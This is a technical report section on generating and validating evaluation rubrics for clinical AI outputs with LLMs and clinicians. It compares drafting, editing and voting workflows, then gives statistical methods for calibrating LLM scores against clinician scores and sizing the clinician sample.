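The most informative experiment removed one step at a time. Removing the step that splits the evidence into facts lowered coverage on HealthBench by only 0.4 points. Removing the step that lists the user's needs lowered it by 14.6 points on HealthBench and 23.9 on LLMEval-Med. The model apparently had less trouble turning medical evidence into criteria than working out what a good answer to a particular user would include.

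### Generic criteria and reversed points

In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) gave a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, physicians' rubrics from 20 similar HealthBench conversations as examples. The similarity between the model's rubric and the physicians' rubric for the same case, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.521 without examples to 0.567 with them. Across 300 conversations, the correlation between scores from the model's rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics rose more, from 0.43 to 0.55.

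In one of their conversations, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. Given no examples, the model wrote criteria about recognising danger signs and arranging a transfer, which are correct but would suit almost any obstetric emergency. The physicians' rubric also includes criteria the model missed. It gives points for working with the staff at the post to find transport, by private vehicle if necessary, and deducts 10 points for advising manoeuvres that a woman in labour cannot perform on herself.

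The example contains another error, which Dhole and Agichtein do not discuss. The model's rubric has five criteria with positive points and five with negative points, but all five negative ones describe good behaviour. One, worth −4 points, reads "Does not downplay the urgency of complications in a resource-limited setting". Under HealthBench's scoring rule, an answer would lose 4 points for not downplaying the urgency. A perfect answer would earn 17 points and lose 17, for a score of zero.

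This error probably affected many of the model's rubrics. Those it wrote without examples gave physician-written answers an average score of −3.5%, compared with 36.6% from the physicians' rubrics. With retrieved examples, the average from the model's rubrics was 40.8%. The rubric for the labour question then had only one reversed criterion, but a perfect answer would still lose 10 of 57 points. An organisation can easily catch such mistakes by scoring an answer it knows is excellent, or avoid them by allowing only positive points, as Hyperscribe does.

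The retrieved examples also led to more repetition. In the new rubric, two criteria reward advice to transfer the patient and a third penalises its absence. Each criterion is reasonable, but together they give this advice far more weight than anyone intended.

Physicians' criteria also have faults, so an LLM's failure to reproduce one is not always a loss. The rubric for the labour question awards 7 points for explaining that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, but deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used an LLM to check the physicians' criteria in HealthBench Professional, and flagged 29.6% for combining several requirements and 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid. These figures are only rough, because the rate for combined requirements varied greatly with the LLM used.

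### Evidence in favour of generated criteria

In one comparison, experts preferred LLM-generated rubrics to human-written ones. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied systems that write long, referenced reports on computer science questions. In their method, an LLM extracts the important points from several systems' reports and merges them into a rubric. Five experts ranked the merged rubrics against human-written ones and ones that an LLM wrote from its own knowledge. The merged rubrics won 70% of their comparisons, those written from the LLM's own knowledge won 40%, and the human-written ones won 28%.

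The study covers only 25 choices of question and rubric set, and the experts judged how complete and usable the rubrics looked but didn't test how well they scored reports. Judging completeness may also favor rubrics drawn from several reports, since pooling reports should make a rubric more complete. The result does show that people's criteria can be incomplete, and that a model does better when it has several answers to work from. In a hospital, those answers could be notes of the same visit from several systems, though the rubric would still miss a test that every system omits.

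Sun and colleagues reduced the gap on RubricBench by learning criteria from pairs of answers. For each of 36,591 pairs in which people had marked the better answer, they asked an LLM which criterion would tell the two answers apart. This produced a bank of about 1,000 criteria. They then trained a small model to learn which criteria suit which task and how much weight to give each. For a new task, the model selects six criteria without seeing the answers.

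With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, these six criteria reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 59.0% for rubrics the judge wrote itself and 83.1% for the human-written rubrics. Accuracy fell to 73.5% when the LLM was asked the usual question of what makes a good answer. It fell to 64.3% when the six criteria had equal weight, so learning how much each criterion matters was necessary in addition to choosing the right ones.

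The result may not carry over to a hospital. The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the training tasks probably still resemble the test tasks unusually closely. The method also requires people to choose between answers instead of writing criteria. Hyperscribe's clinicians already make such choices when they pick the best and worst notes, but their 823 cases would supply far fewer pairs. On the safety pairs, the learned criteria still scored lower than the human ones, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

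Overall, the learned criteria were right where the human-written ones were wrong on about 13% of pairs, and the reverse was true on about another 13%. At least one of the two was right on 96%. This supports using both kinds on the same case, although someone would have to decide which to believe when they disagree.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, improved generated rubrics without using human preferences. They had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics per task and kept the one that best separated a strong model's answers from a weak model's. GPT-5.1 then added criteria, partly by writing deliberately bad answers and looking for defects the rubric had missed. Finally, they removed criteria that the weak model's answers met more often than the strong model's, or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

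One of their HealthBench examples shows why that last step is needed. A user's friend has eaten peanuts and has a swollen throat and trouble breathing. GPT-5.1 added a criterion that the answer should not state with certainty whether this is anaphylaxis. This criterion penalised an answer that named the emergency outright and favoured a more hedged one that the physicians' rubric had scored lower. When this and three other criteria were added, the correlation with the physicians' ranking of eight answers fell from 0.61 to 0.42. It rose to 0.93 after the last step removed the misleading criteria.

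Few cases improved this much. Over 1,704 HealthBench conversations, the average correlation rose from 0.339 for the selected draft to 0.388 after two rounds of changes. Combining all five drafts gave 0.367, so extra sampling helped a little here, but the combined rubrics had 90 criteria. A correlation of 0.388 is equivalent to a Kendall's tau of about 0.26, below the 0.34 to 0.46 between clinicians' and o3's rubrics in the Hyperscribe study. The two studies differ in many ways, but this fits the idea that LLMs are better suited to checking a note against a transcript than to open-ended health advice.

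The method also assumes that the stronger model gives better answers. If the stronger model omitted follow-up tests more often than the weaker one, the last step would delete the criterion that could detect the omissions. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the rubrics.

Newer models have not solved the problem so far. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% on RubricBench with its own rubrics and 61.1% without any, and *Rubricon* reached 59.8% on the pairs where its scores differed clearly. GPT-5.4 is the newest model used to write rubrics in any of these studies. The leading models of late 2026 are more capable and may write better criteria, so an organisation should test the model it plans to use instead of relying on these percentages.

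### Which kinds of criteria to expect

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) found that LLMs reliably produce clear, task-relevant criteria, but score less reliably with them on factual, knowledge-heavy material. The table applies the findings to the hypothetical lisinopril visit. Its ratings are judgements based on the studies above, since none of them counts omissions by type in clinical notes.

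| Kind of criterion | Example | What to expect from an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in the source | Records the new dose | Usually present |
| Standard good practice | Mentions common side effects | Usually present, often too general |
| Needs of this patient | Records that she can only get to the clinic on Fridays | Often missing unless the prompt asks for such needs |
| Missing information | Leaves out a blood pressure that nobody measured | Often missing, and sometimes reversed |
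| Limits on what to include | Does not add a diagnosis that the doctor did not make | Often missing |
| Relative importance | Gives the kidney test more weight than the layout | Unreliable, with duplicated or reversed points |

Needlessly strict criteria are easier to notice than missing ones, because they lower the scores of good notes and a clinician who reads a few low-scoring notes will soon find them. A missing criterion raises the scores of bad notes, so someone has to read notes that the rubric has passed to find it.

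## Having clinicians edit, select or reuse criteria

Clinicians and an LLM can both contribute to a rubric. The LLM can draft criteria for a clinician to edit before anyone uses them to score an output, or propose criteria for a panel of clinicians to vote on. Clinicians can also write a bank of reusable criteria, from which the LLM picks the ones that suit each case. These methods can all save clinicians' time, but a rubric that a clinician has approved may still consist mostly of criteria that originated with the LLM.

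### An LLM drafts and a clinician edits

Hisada and colleagues worked this way when they adapted HealthBench for Japan. Many of the original criteria were based on foreign emergency numbers, drugs or guidelines. Each of the 79 conversations went through five steps.

1. GPT-5.5 translated the conversation and its criteria into Japanese.
2. GPT-5.5 searched Japanese medical sources and drafted an adapted version of each criterion, with citations.
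3. A specialist compared the original, the plain translation and the draft, then adopted one of the two Japanese versions, rewrote the criterion or deleted it. The specialist could also add criteria and change the points.
4. Two other physicians reviewed the result without knowing whether each criterion came from the translation, the draft or the specialist.
5. A group led by the project's own physicians settled whatever the reviewers had raised.

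The specialists adopted the LLM's draft for 80.7% of the 1,030 criteria, adopted the plain translation for 14.5%, and rewrote 4.4%. Both reviewers then passed 93.6% of the criteria.

These figures show that an LLM can adapt physicians' criteria, which is easier than writing new ones. HealthBench's physicians had already decided what a good answer should contain and what each item was worth. For 140 of the criteria, the draft was identical to the translation, so the specialist had no choice to make.

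The 93.6% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two reviewers flagged 65 criteria between them but agreed on at most three. If each had found most of the faults, they would have flagged many of the same criteria. Some flags may have been matters of taste, but with so little overlap, a third reviewer would probably have found more to change.

In one case a specialist approved a bad criterion despite a warning. A breastfeeding woman on the antidepressant sertraline asked when to take her dose to feel less groggy. The original rubric gave 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose, but deducted 10 for recommending either without sending her to her psychiatrist. GPT-5.5 flagged the conflict, but the specialist adopted the draft anyway. A reviewer caught the error, and the final rubric deducts 10 points for the suggestion.

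Hisada and colleagues found that the physicians deleted, split and reweighted criteria, while the LLM tended to make criteria longer. They present this as a difference in ability, but they had instructed the LLM not to delete, add, merge or split criteria or change points. An LLM allowed to make these changes might make some of them.

To measure the effect of the adaptation, they also scored 18 models with the plain translation. The two versions ranked the models similarly (tau 0.817). In 44 conversations, the conversation itself needed no change, so they could grade the same answers with both versions. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when unchanged criteria were graded a second time. For a user with chest pain, the translated rubric still required Brazil's emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers met that criterion. When the criterion was changed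 to require Japan's number (119), 48 of the 54 answers met it.

Verdicts flipped most often (28.3% of the time) on criteria that someone changed after the specialist had finished. These late corrections were few, but they affected scores more than the routine ones. A hospital that uses another country's rubrics unedited may still pick the best system, but it should not trust the individual verdicts or use them to set a pass mark.

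### How much depends on the editor

The LLM in the Japanese project started from physicians' criteria, but *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) had an LLM write the criteria itself. The project was building a model that advises on inpatient care. The LLM that wrote the rubrics could see each patient's whole admission, including what happened after the model had to give its advice. Two spine surgeons and two family doctors then edited the rubrics, which had about 11 criteria each. They had to mark every criterion as suitable or unsuitable before they could continue, and they could also reword, reorder and add criteria.

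| | Spine surgeons | Family doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria reviewed | 1,136 | 1,360 |
| Marked not relevant | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Reworded | 3.4% | 0% |
| Added, as a share of the LLM's criteria | 2.7% | 0% |

The surgeons edited much more than the family doctors, but one of the two surgeons made 33 of their 38 rewordings and all 30 of their additions. An edit rate therefore depends at least as much on the editor as on the draft. The additions included ordinary requirements, such as examining the patient first and preventing blood clots after surgery. The family doctors' rubrics may have had no such gaps, or the doctors may not have looked for them.

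The clinicians kept only 27 of the 71 criteria with negative points (38%), compared with 89% of criteria overall. Negative criteria penalise unsafe advice, so rejecting most of them could leave a rubric with few criteria that test safety. The rejected criteria may have been badly written, given how often an LLM reversed the points in the *RubricRAG* example. Either way, an organisation should ask its editors to repair negative criteria instead of only rejecting them.

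The clinicians had limited independence because they could not change the weights and the LLM's own reference answer was on the screen while they worked.

### Anchoring and inattentive approval

Clinicians may change little in a draft rubric because it is good, because it has shaped their idea of what the rubric should contain (anchoring), or because they are approving criteria without reading them closely. No published experiment seems to have tested these explanations with clinicians editing rubrics, so the evidence comes from other kinds of annotation.

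*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that an LLM's suggestions influenced crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and left open whether experts would be influenced less. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested people who checked AI-generated entries in tables of emissions data. Those with a more negative attitude to AI were more accurate overall, although they also changed more entries that were right. When participants had to supply a correction for every error they reported, they made fewer corrections and missed more errors. Clinicians editing a rubric have the same incentive to let errors through, because approving a criterion takes one click and rejecting it may mean writing a better one.

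A high edit rate does not guarantee independence either. In a study of video labelling, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators accepted only 24.2% of the AI's suggested segments unchanged. The study still warns of anchoring, since people can adjust a model's suggestions without considering a different structure.

Experts may also make only small edits because they cannot see how larger ones would affect the scores. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) follows a team building a chatbot for university teachers. The developers drafted the evaluation criteria themselves and knew that they were generic. Teaching experts revised the criteria in three 90-minute workshops but made mostly minor changes, partly because they could not test a new wording and see how the scores changed.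 A hospital can remove this obstacle by letting clinicians re-score a few notes after each edit. At Hyperscribe's grading prices, the re-scoring would cost almost nothing.

The simplest protection against anchoring is to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the LLM's draft. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), who labelled texts by what they reveal about the speaker, did this and saw the LLM's judgement afterwards. On a set of disputed items, the labels people had originally applied were nearly always right, but in most categories they had missed a large share of the examples, often about half. The LLM was still useful because it found some of those. A clinician could likewise list the essential criteria for a case, then check the draft for anything they forgot. The list can be short, since even two human-written criteria helped a lot on RubricBench.

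### Testing the editing process

The edit rate alone cannot distinguish good drafts from careless approval, but an organisation can find out in other ways.

Reviewers can judge criteria without knowing who wrote them. Hisada and colleagues' reviewers flagged 14.1% of the plain translations, 5.0% of the adopted drafts and 6.7% of the specialists' own rewrites. They evidently did not approve everything, and they found the drafts about as sound as the specialists' wording, although there were only 45 rewrites to compare.

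It can also plant faulty criteria. In the rubric for the hypothetical lisinopril visit, someone could change the dose, reverse the points on a criterion or remove the one on the kidney-function test. Suppose editors normally change 4% of an LLM's criteria.

| Planted faults caught | Estimated faulty criteria in the drafts | Still faulty after editing |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 (90%) | 4% / 0.9 = 4.4% | 0.4% |
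| 6 of 20 (30%) | 4% / 0.3 = 13.3% | 9.3% |

The same edit rate is reassuring in the first row but alarming in the second. The calculation assumes that planted faults are as easy to spot as real ones and that every ordinary edit corrects a real fault. Twenty planted faults give only a rough estimate. If clinicians catch 6 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 15% and 52%. Someone must also remove the planted faults before the rubrics are used.

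The most informative check is to have other clinicians write rubrics from scratch for a sample of the edited cases. In the first version of Hyperscribe, the median tau was 0.55 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.39 between a clinician's rubric and the LLM's. A tau of about 0.53 between edited drafts and from-scratch rubrics would mean that editing had supplied most of what the LLM lacked, while 0.40 would mean that it had changed little except the wording. The check works only where unedited drafts agree with clinicians' rubrics clearly less than those rubrics agree with each other. In the last version of Hyperscribe, both figures were 0.42, so there was no gap for editing to close.

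Time logs are an easy additional way to spot rushed work. In a separate task for Nagar and colleagues, the surgeon who had edited the most criteria chose between pairs of AI answers in a median of 13 seconds. GPT-5's answers averaged about 3,000 characters and the new model's about 8,300. If the timer covered the reading, that surgeon cannot have read them all properly. A clinician who works carefully on one task may still rush the next, so each task needs its own check.

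### An LLM proposes and a panel votes

In *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a panel approved criteria for a test in which models interview simulated patients. Most of the criteria are questions that a competent doctor would ask.

1. An LLM proposes several sets of criteria for a case, drawing on clinical guidelines.
2. A second LLM scores each set, and a further check looks for faults such as missing warning signs.
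3. An LLM revises the sets that fail and submits them again.
4. Three experts independently vote to keep or delete each criterion, and can suggest changes to it.
5. Criteria with at least two votes to keep go forward. The last step merges duplicates and applies the experts' suggestions.

The result was more than 60,000 criteria for 5,200 synthetic patients, or about 12 per patient. Gong and colleagues do not say how many criteria the experts deleted or how long the review took. If each vote took 10 seconds, the experts would together spend about six minutes voting on each case, or about 500 hours in total, plus the time each expert needs to read the cases.

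Voting prevents one careless or eccentric expert from deciding alone, but it helps only when the experts are reasonably attentive. If each of three experts independently rejects a faulty criterion with probability p, the majority rejects it with probability p²(3 − 2p). For p = 0.7 this is 0.78, slightly better than one expert. For p = 0.3 it is 0.22, so three inattentive experts would catch fewer faults by voting than one would alone.

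A panel that only votes on the LLM's criteria also cannot add one that the LLM omitted, such as the kidney-function test. Even if the LLM includes the test, the panel deletes it when only one expert in three considers it essential. Since LLMs tend to omit the needs of the particular patient, a panel should be able to add criteria before it votes. A single expert should also be able to have a deletion reconsidered on safety grounds.

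### Clinicians write a bank of criteria

A bank of reusable criteria lets evaluators apply clinicians' work to many cases. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, built one from the physician-written criteria for HealthBench's health-data tasks, such as turning a parent's description of an earache into a structured note. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and experts corrected the groups. The team then condensed each group into one general criterion, for a total of 29. Two experts checked 500 of the group assignments and reached 95% agreement.

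For each new conversation, an LLM rates the relevance of all 29 criteria from 1 to 5 and keeps those above a fixed threshold. It keeps 11.5 on average, close to the 10.5 that physicians wrote for each conversation. Its choices matched the physicians' 83% of the time. If that figure counts every decision to keep or drop a criterion, the LLM's choices differ from the physicians' on about five criteria per conversation. Dropping every criterion would match the physicians at least 64% of the time, because their criteria cover at most 10.5 of the 29 on average.

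The criteria's generality is a bigger problem than their selection. One is that the response "should include the correct differential diagnoses", but the grader has to know which diagnoses are correct. Another, requiring an appropriate follow-up plan, is as vague as the wording that failed the best-worst test in the lisinopril example. The criteria now contain little of the physicians' knowledge of the individual case. Yang and colleagues used the bank to train and prompt models, but tested them with the original case-specific rubrics, partly to avoid judging a model by the criteria used to train it.

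Google has used a similar method for evaluation itself. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes replacing rating scales for answers about metabolic health with many yes-or-no questions. Raters agreed with each other more on these questions than on the scales, but there were too many for people to answer. Gemini therefore selected the relevant questions for each answer, which cut evaluation time by more than half and kept the higher agreement. The selection did not have to be perfect to achieve this, since it matched the majority view of three medical experts only 77% of the time.

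The yes-or-no questions were also better at detecting poor answers. For 141 people with metabolic conditions, the researchers had a model answer once with the person's full health data and once without the key measurements. Scores from the yes-or-no questions consistently fell when the data were missing, but scores from the rating scales often did not.

This method saves time in grading, not in writing criteria. It also has a weakness for clinical notes, because Gemini was given the answer as well as the question when selecting criteria. If a note never mentions follow-up, the selector may leave out the follow-up criteria as irrelevant, and the note then loses no marks for the omission. The Health-SCORE selector is safer because it is given only the conversation. An organisation should fix the criteria for each case before looking at any output, which also ensures that every version of a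 system is graded on the same criteria.

A bank of reusable criteria works well for requirements that recur in nearly every case, such as not inventing examination findings. Clinicians can then spend their time on the two or three criteria specific to each patient.

### How to count each arrangement

An edited draft counts as clinician-authored if the clinician had full authority over it. The CLR-voyance rubrics do not qualify, because the editors could not change the weights. A panel that can only keep or delete criteria does not have full authority either. When an LLM selects criteria from a clinician-written bank, its selection determines what each case requires, so the rubric should count as clinician-authored only if a clinician confirms the selection and can add to it.

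| Arrangement | Clinician minutes per case | Independence from the LLM | Fit for the human baseline? | Counts towards the clinician share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician writes from scratch | About 34 (Hyperscribe, 5 criteria) | High, if the clinician sees no draft | Yes | Yes |
| LLM drafts, clinician edits | 30 planned, or 60 with two reviewers (JHealthBench-L, 13 criteria) | Partial, and depends on the editor | No | Yes, listed separately as edited |
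| LLM proposes, panel votes | About 6 for voting (assumed), plus three readings of the case | Low for omissions | No | No, listed as panel-approved |
| LLM selects from clinicians' bank | Almost none once the bank exists | High for the wording, low for the selection | No | Only if a clinician confirms the selection |

These times are only roughly comparable because they do not all cover the same work. The planned editing time per case was close to Hyperscribe's time for writing from scratch, but editing produced more than twice as many criteria.

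A rubric that an LLM drafted and a clinician edited cannot serve as the baseline for judging that LLM's criteria. If the clinician keeps nine of ten equally weighted criteria, the draft and the edited rubric will rank outputs almost identically, whether or not the criteria are good. The LLM would then appear to agree with clinicians far more closely than clinicians agree with each other.

Suppose a hospital has 100 cases with one rubric each. Clinicians write 10 of the rubrics from scratch and edit drafts of another 30 with full authority. A panel votes on 20, and an LLM assembles the other 40 from a bank without further review. The clinician share is 40%, counting the rubrics clinicians wrote or edited, although the hospital could truthfully advertise that clinicians contributed to every rubric. The hospital can use only the 10 rubrics written from scratch to check whether the LLM's criteria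 match what clinicians would have written.

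## Calculating how many clinician rubrics are needed

An organisation can calculate how many clinician rubrics it needs if it knows how much clinicians' scores and an LLM's scores differ from case to case, and what each kind of rubric costs. At Hyperscribe's prices, and with plenty of cases, it may need as few as one clinician case for every 29 LLM cases. With a few hundred cases, the ratio is closer to one in three, and under some conditions LLM-generated rubrics save nothing. The calculation applies only to estimating the average score that clinicians' rubrics would have given.

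### Correcting the LLM's average

The organisation scores one output for each of N cases with LLM-generated rubrics. For n further cases, the calibration set, it scores the output twice, once with a rubric that a clinician wrote from scratch and once with the LLM's. The corrected estimate is

average LLM score over the N cases + average of (clinician score − LLM score) over the n calibration cases

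In the earlier comparison of five notes, the LLM's rubric gave scores of 100, 95, 88, 98 and 80, and clinician A's gave 95, 88, 80, 92 and 70. Clinician A's scores were 7.2 points lower on average. If scores from the LLM's rubrics average 92 over 1,000 other cases, the corrected estimate is 92 − 7.2 = 84.8.

This removes the LLM's average bias, whatever its size. If the LLM's rubrics score notes 7 points too high on average, the first part of the sum is 7 points too high and the second part averages −7. A poor LLM makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The only firm requirement is that the calibration cases are a random sample of the same kind of cases. If clinicians write rubrics only for the visits they find interesting, the correction will be right for those visits but may be wrong for others.

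For separate samples, the variance of the estimate is approximately

s_L²/N + s_D²/n

Here s_L is the standard deviation of the LLM's scores across cases, and s_D is the standard deviation of the clinician-minus-LLM differences. The standard error is the square root of the total, and a 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error. Adding LLM rubrics shrinks only the first term. Once N is large, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from s_D²/n, and reducing it requires more clinician rubrics.

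Leaving out the clinicians makes the result look more reliable than it is. With 5,000 LLM-scored cases and a standard deviation of 28 points, the standard error is 0.4 points, but this does not reflect a bias of 7 points. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) found in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that 95% confidence intervals calculated from an LLM judge's raw scores contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. After correction with a small set of expert labels, about 95% of the intervals contained it.

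### The cheapest split

Let c_L be the cost of an LLM-scored case and c_C the cost of a clinician-scored one. One more LLM case lowers the variance by about s_L²/N², and one more clinician case lowers it by about s_D²/n². Money is well divided when a dollar buys the same reduction either way:

s_L² / (c_L × N²) = s_D² / (c_C × n²)

Rearranging gives the cheapest ratio of clinician cases to LLM cases:

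n/N = (s_D/s_L) × √(c_L/c_C)

The total cost of reaching a chosen standard error is then (s_L√c_L + s_D√c_C)² divided by the square of that standard error. If the two standard deviations are equal and a clinician rubric costs 400 times as much as an LLM rubric, there should be about 20 LLM rubrics for each clinician rubric, because the ratio depends on the square root of the relative cost.

Landesberg and Narayan derive the same rule, which they call the square-root law, but use a more elaborate correction. They fit a rising curve that converts the judge's scores into expected expert scores, allowing for answer length, so the uncertainty of that curve replaces s_D.

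The method was tested on 4,961 user prompts, each answered by five versions of an AI assistant, one of which was instructed to mislead the user. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, was the cheap judge. GPT-5 stood in for a human expert and cost about 16 times as much. With expert labels on 5% of the prompts, the corrected scores put 99% of the pairs of versions in the right order, for $4.05 instead of $55. Across all the sample sizes and label fractions tested, corrected scores ordered an average of 94% of pairs correctly, compared with 91% for uncorrected scores. The correction therefore mattered far more for estimating how good a version was than for ranking it.

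In an example with 1,000 prompts and expert labels for 50 of them (5%), the calibration caused about 90% of the variance but accounted for only 44% of the spending. By their own law, 5% was too little, because these two shares are equal at the cheapest split, which here was expert labels for about 17% of prompts. On their figures, the same money would have bought 83 expert labels and about 490 prompts, and lowered the standard error by about 13%.

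Neither percentage is a target for a hospital. The 17% is largely due to the expert costing only 16 times as much as the judge. If the expert cost 421 times as much, as in the example below, the same law would give 3%. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano also come from the same company and used the same instructions, so they probably differ less than a clinician and an LLM do. Landesberg and Narayan ran a second test on computer code, which can be checked by running it. Using true results for 5% of the samples reduced the error by 18%, and using them for 25% reduced it by 60%.

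### An illustrative sample size

Suppose a hospital wants a standard error of 1 point, or a margin of about 2 points either way. It assumes that s_L is 28 points, roughly the spread of scores for the later versions of Hyperscribe, that clinicians' scores have the same spread, and that s_D is 20 points. A clinician rubric costs $29.50, the published Hyperscribe figure. An LLM-scored case costs 7 cents, about what it cost in that study to generate a rubric and use it to score one note twice.

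The cheapest ratio of clinician cases to LLM cases is (20/28) × √(0.07/29.50), or 3.5%. The hospital needs about 427 clinician cases and 12,300 LLM cases, which cost about $13,500 in total. With clinician rubrics alone, it would need 28², or 784, cases and pay about $23,100. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Clinician cases | LLM cases | Cost with both | Cost with clinicians alone |
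|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 427 | 12,300 | $13,500 | $23,100 |
| s_D is 10 | 114 | 6,500 | $3,800 | $23,100 |
| s_D is 28 | 822 | 16,900 | $25,400 | $23,100 |
| A clinician rubric costs $56 | 420 | 16,600 | $24,700 | $43,900 |
| Every case needs a new note, at 26 cents | 459 | 6,100 | $15,700 | $23,300 |

The result depends far more on s_D than on prices. Using the LLM's rubrics saves more than four-fifths of the cost when s_D is 10 points, but nothing when it is 28. Raising the price of a clinician rubric to $56, the safer figure for planning, barely changes the number of clinician cases.

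s_D is also the least known of these quantities. Shah and colleagues do not report it, and it cannot be calculated from Kendall's tau, so a hospital has to measure it in a pilot. A small pilot gives an imprecise estimate. If 50 pilot cases gave an s_D of 20, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 25, and the hospital would need between about 300 and 650 clinician cases. Planning for the upper half of that range is safer.

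The number of LLM cases matters much less. If the hospital stops at 5,000 LLM cases, it needs about 475 clinician cases instead of 427, and the total cost rises only to $14,400. For the earlier budget of 5,000 cases, a clinician share of 5% (250 cases) would give a standard error of about 1.3 points, and a share of 20% would give about 0.7.

Reusing clinician rubrics makes it worth writing more of them. If the hospital uses the same rubrics for four rounds of testing, the clinicians' cost per round falls to about a quarter, and the cheapest ratio roughly doubles, to 7%. The hospital can also rerun the rubrics on each new version, for a few cents a case, to remeasure the correction.

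The formula also assumes that all cases are independent. Hyperscribe's real cases came from 168 patients, about 4.4 cases each. If scores for the same patient have a correlation of 0.3, a hospital with a similar number of cases per patient would need about twice as many cases of both kinds.

### When only 823 cases exist

Few organisations have 12,300 cases. With 823, as in the Hyperscribe study, the answer depends on what the hospital wants to know.

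If the goal is to estimate how the system would do on future patients, the 823 cases are a sample, and even clinician rubrics for all of them would leave a standard error of 0.98 (28/√823). If the calibration cases are among the 823, the variance becomes s_D²/n + (s_C² − s_D²)/N, where s_C is the standard deviation of the clinicians' scores. A standard error of 1 then requires 750 clinician rubrics, compared with 784 without the LLM, so the LLM's rubrics save about $1,000 out of $23,100.

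Or it may only want the average that clinicians' rubrics would have given on these 823 cases, for example to compare two versions on a fixed test set. The LLM has scored every case, so its average has no sampling error, and the variance is

(s_D²/n) × (1 − n/823)

The last factor is there because the uncertainty disappears once clinicians have covered every case. A standard error of 1 now requires 270 clinician rubrics with the LLM and 402 without it, so using the LLM cuts the cost by about a third, from $11,900 to $8,000. But the result describes only those cases, so the hospital shouldn't present it as the system's expected performance in its clinics.

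### When LLM rubrics save nothing

LLM-generated rubrics reduce the cost only if

s_D + s_L × √(c_L/c_C) < s_C

In the example, s_D must therefore be below about 26.6 points. If the two kinds of score have equal spreads, they must correlate across cases at 0.55 or more. A hospital can check this with its pilot before commissioning anything else.

Some of the loss at lower correlations comes from subtracting the LLM's whole score. If the correlation is only 0.5, the hospital can multiply every LLM score by 0.5 before making the same correction. This would lower the cost in the "s_D is 28" row from $25,400 to about $18,300, but the hospital must estimate the multiplier from the same few calibration cases. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) compared the two approaches on social-science texts. On online comments that people had coded for hate speech, human labels alone gave an error of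 5.2 percentage points. Correcting three LLMs' yes-or-no labels directly raised the error to between 5.7 and 6.3 points, while learning how much to rely on each LLM lowered it to 4.8 or 4.9.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a general break-even condition for accept-or-reject decisions. Let p be the true share of acceptable outputs, a the share of acceptable outputs that the LLM accepts, b the share of unacceptable outputs that it accepts, and q the share it accepts overall. The LLM saves money if

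(√A + √(D × c_L/c_C))² < p(1 − p)

where

A = (p√(a(1 − a)) + (1 − p)√(b(1 − b)))² / (a − b)²

D = q(1 − q) / (a − b)²

A measures the uncertainty in estimating the LLM's error rates from clinicians' labels, and D measures the uncertainty from the LLM's own sample. The condition has the same form as the one for scores. The target precision cancels out, so whether an LLM saves money does not depend on how precise the estimate must be.

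When most notes are acceptable, high agreement with clinicians is again a poor guide to whether using the LLM lowers costs. Suppose that 80% of notes are acceptable and the LLM accepts 95% of those. If it also accepts 40% of the unacceptable notes, it agrees with clinicians 88% of the time but costs 74% more than using clinicians alone. If it accepts only 10% of the unacceptable notes, agreement rises only to 94%, but it costs 44% less than using clinicians alone.

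Choi and colleagues found this pattern on multiple-choice questions. Only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge model with a tested model reduced the number of human labels needed on a text benchmark, and none did on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. These figures exclude the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure b, so the practical result would be worse.

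The condition is too pessimistic for a hospital with a random calibration set, because it applies only to a correction that estimates a and b separately and divides by the gap between them. In the 88% example, simply subtracting the LLM's decisions from the clinicians' would require about a quarter fewer clinician labels than using clinicians alone. Landesberg and Narayan also found that correcting for error rates gave intervals nine times as wide as their own method, which calibrates the judge's continuous scores. However, the error-rate correction still works when the proportion of good outputs differs between the calibration set and the test cases, a difference that badly biased their method.

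### Letting LLM scores organise the clinicians' sample

A hospital can avoid the correction by using the LLM's scores only to decide which cases clinicians see. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) recommends this as the starting procedure. For clinical notes, it would work as follows.

1. Score every case with an LLM-generated rubric.
2. Sort the cases by score and divide them into five to ten bands, or fewer if the budget is small.
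3. Draw cases at random from each band in proportion to its size, and have clinicians write rubrics for them.
4. Average the clinicians' scores within each band, then weight each band by its share of all the cases.

The final figure contains only clinicians' scores. The LLM's ratings are used to give the sample the right mix of notes rated high and low. On three sets of human preferences, Liu and colleagues found that sampling without bands gave 7% to 62% more squared error than sampling with ten bands. With the bands in place, the best possible linear correction removed only another 1% to 3.5%. Each set had at least 648 items, with labels for a quarter of them. None of the sets was clinical, but the procedure is simple enough to try on an existing calibration set.

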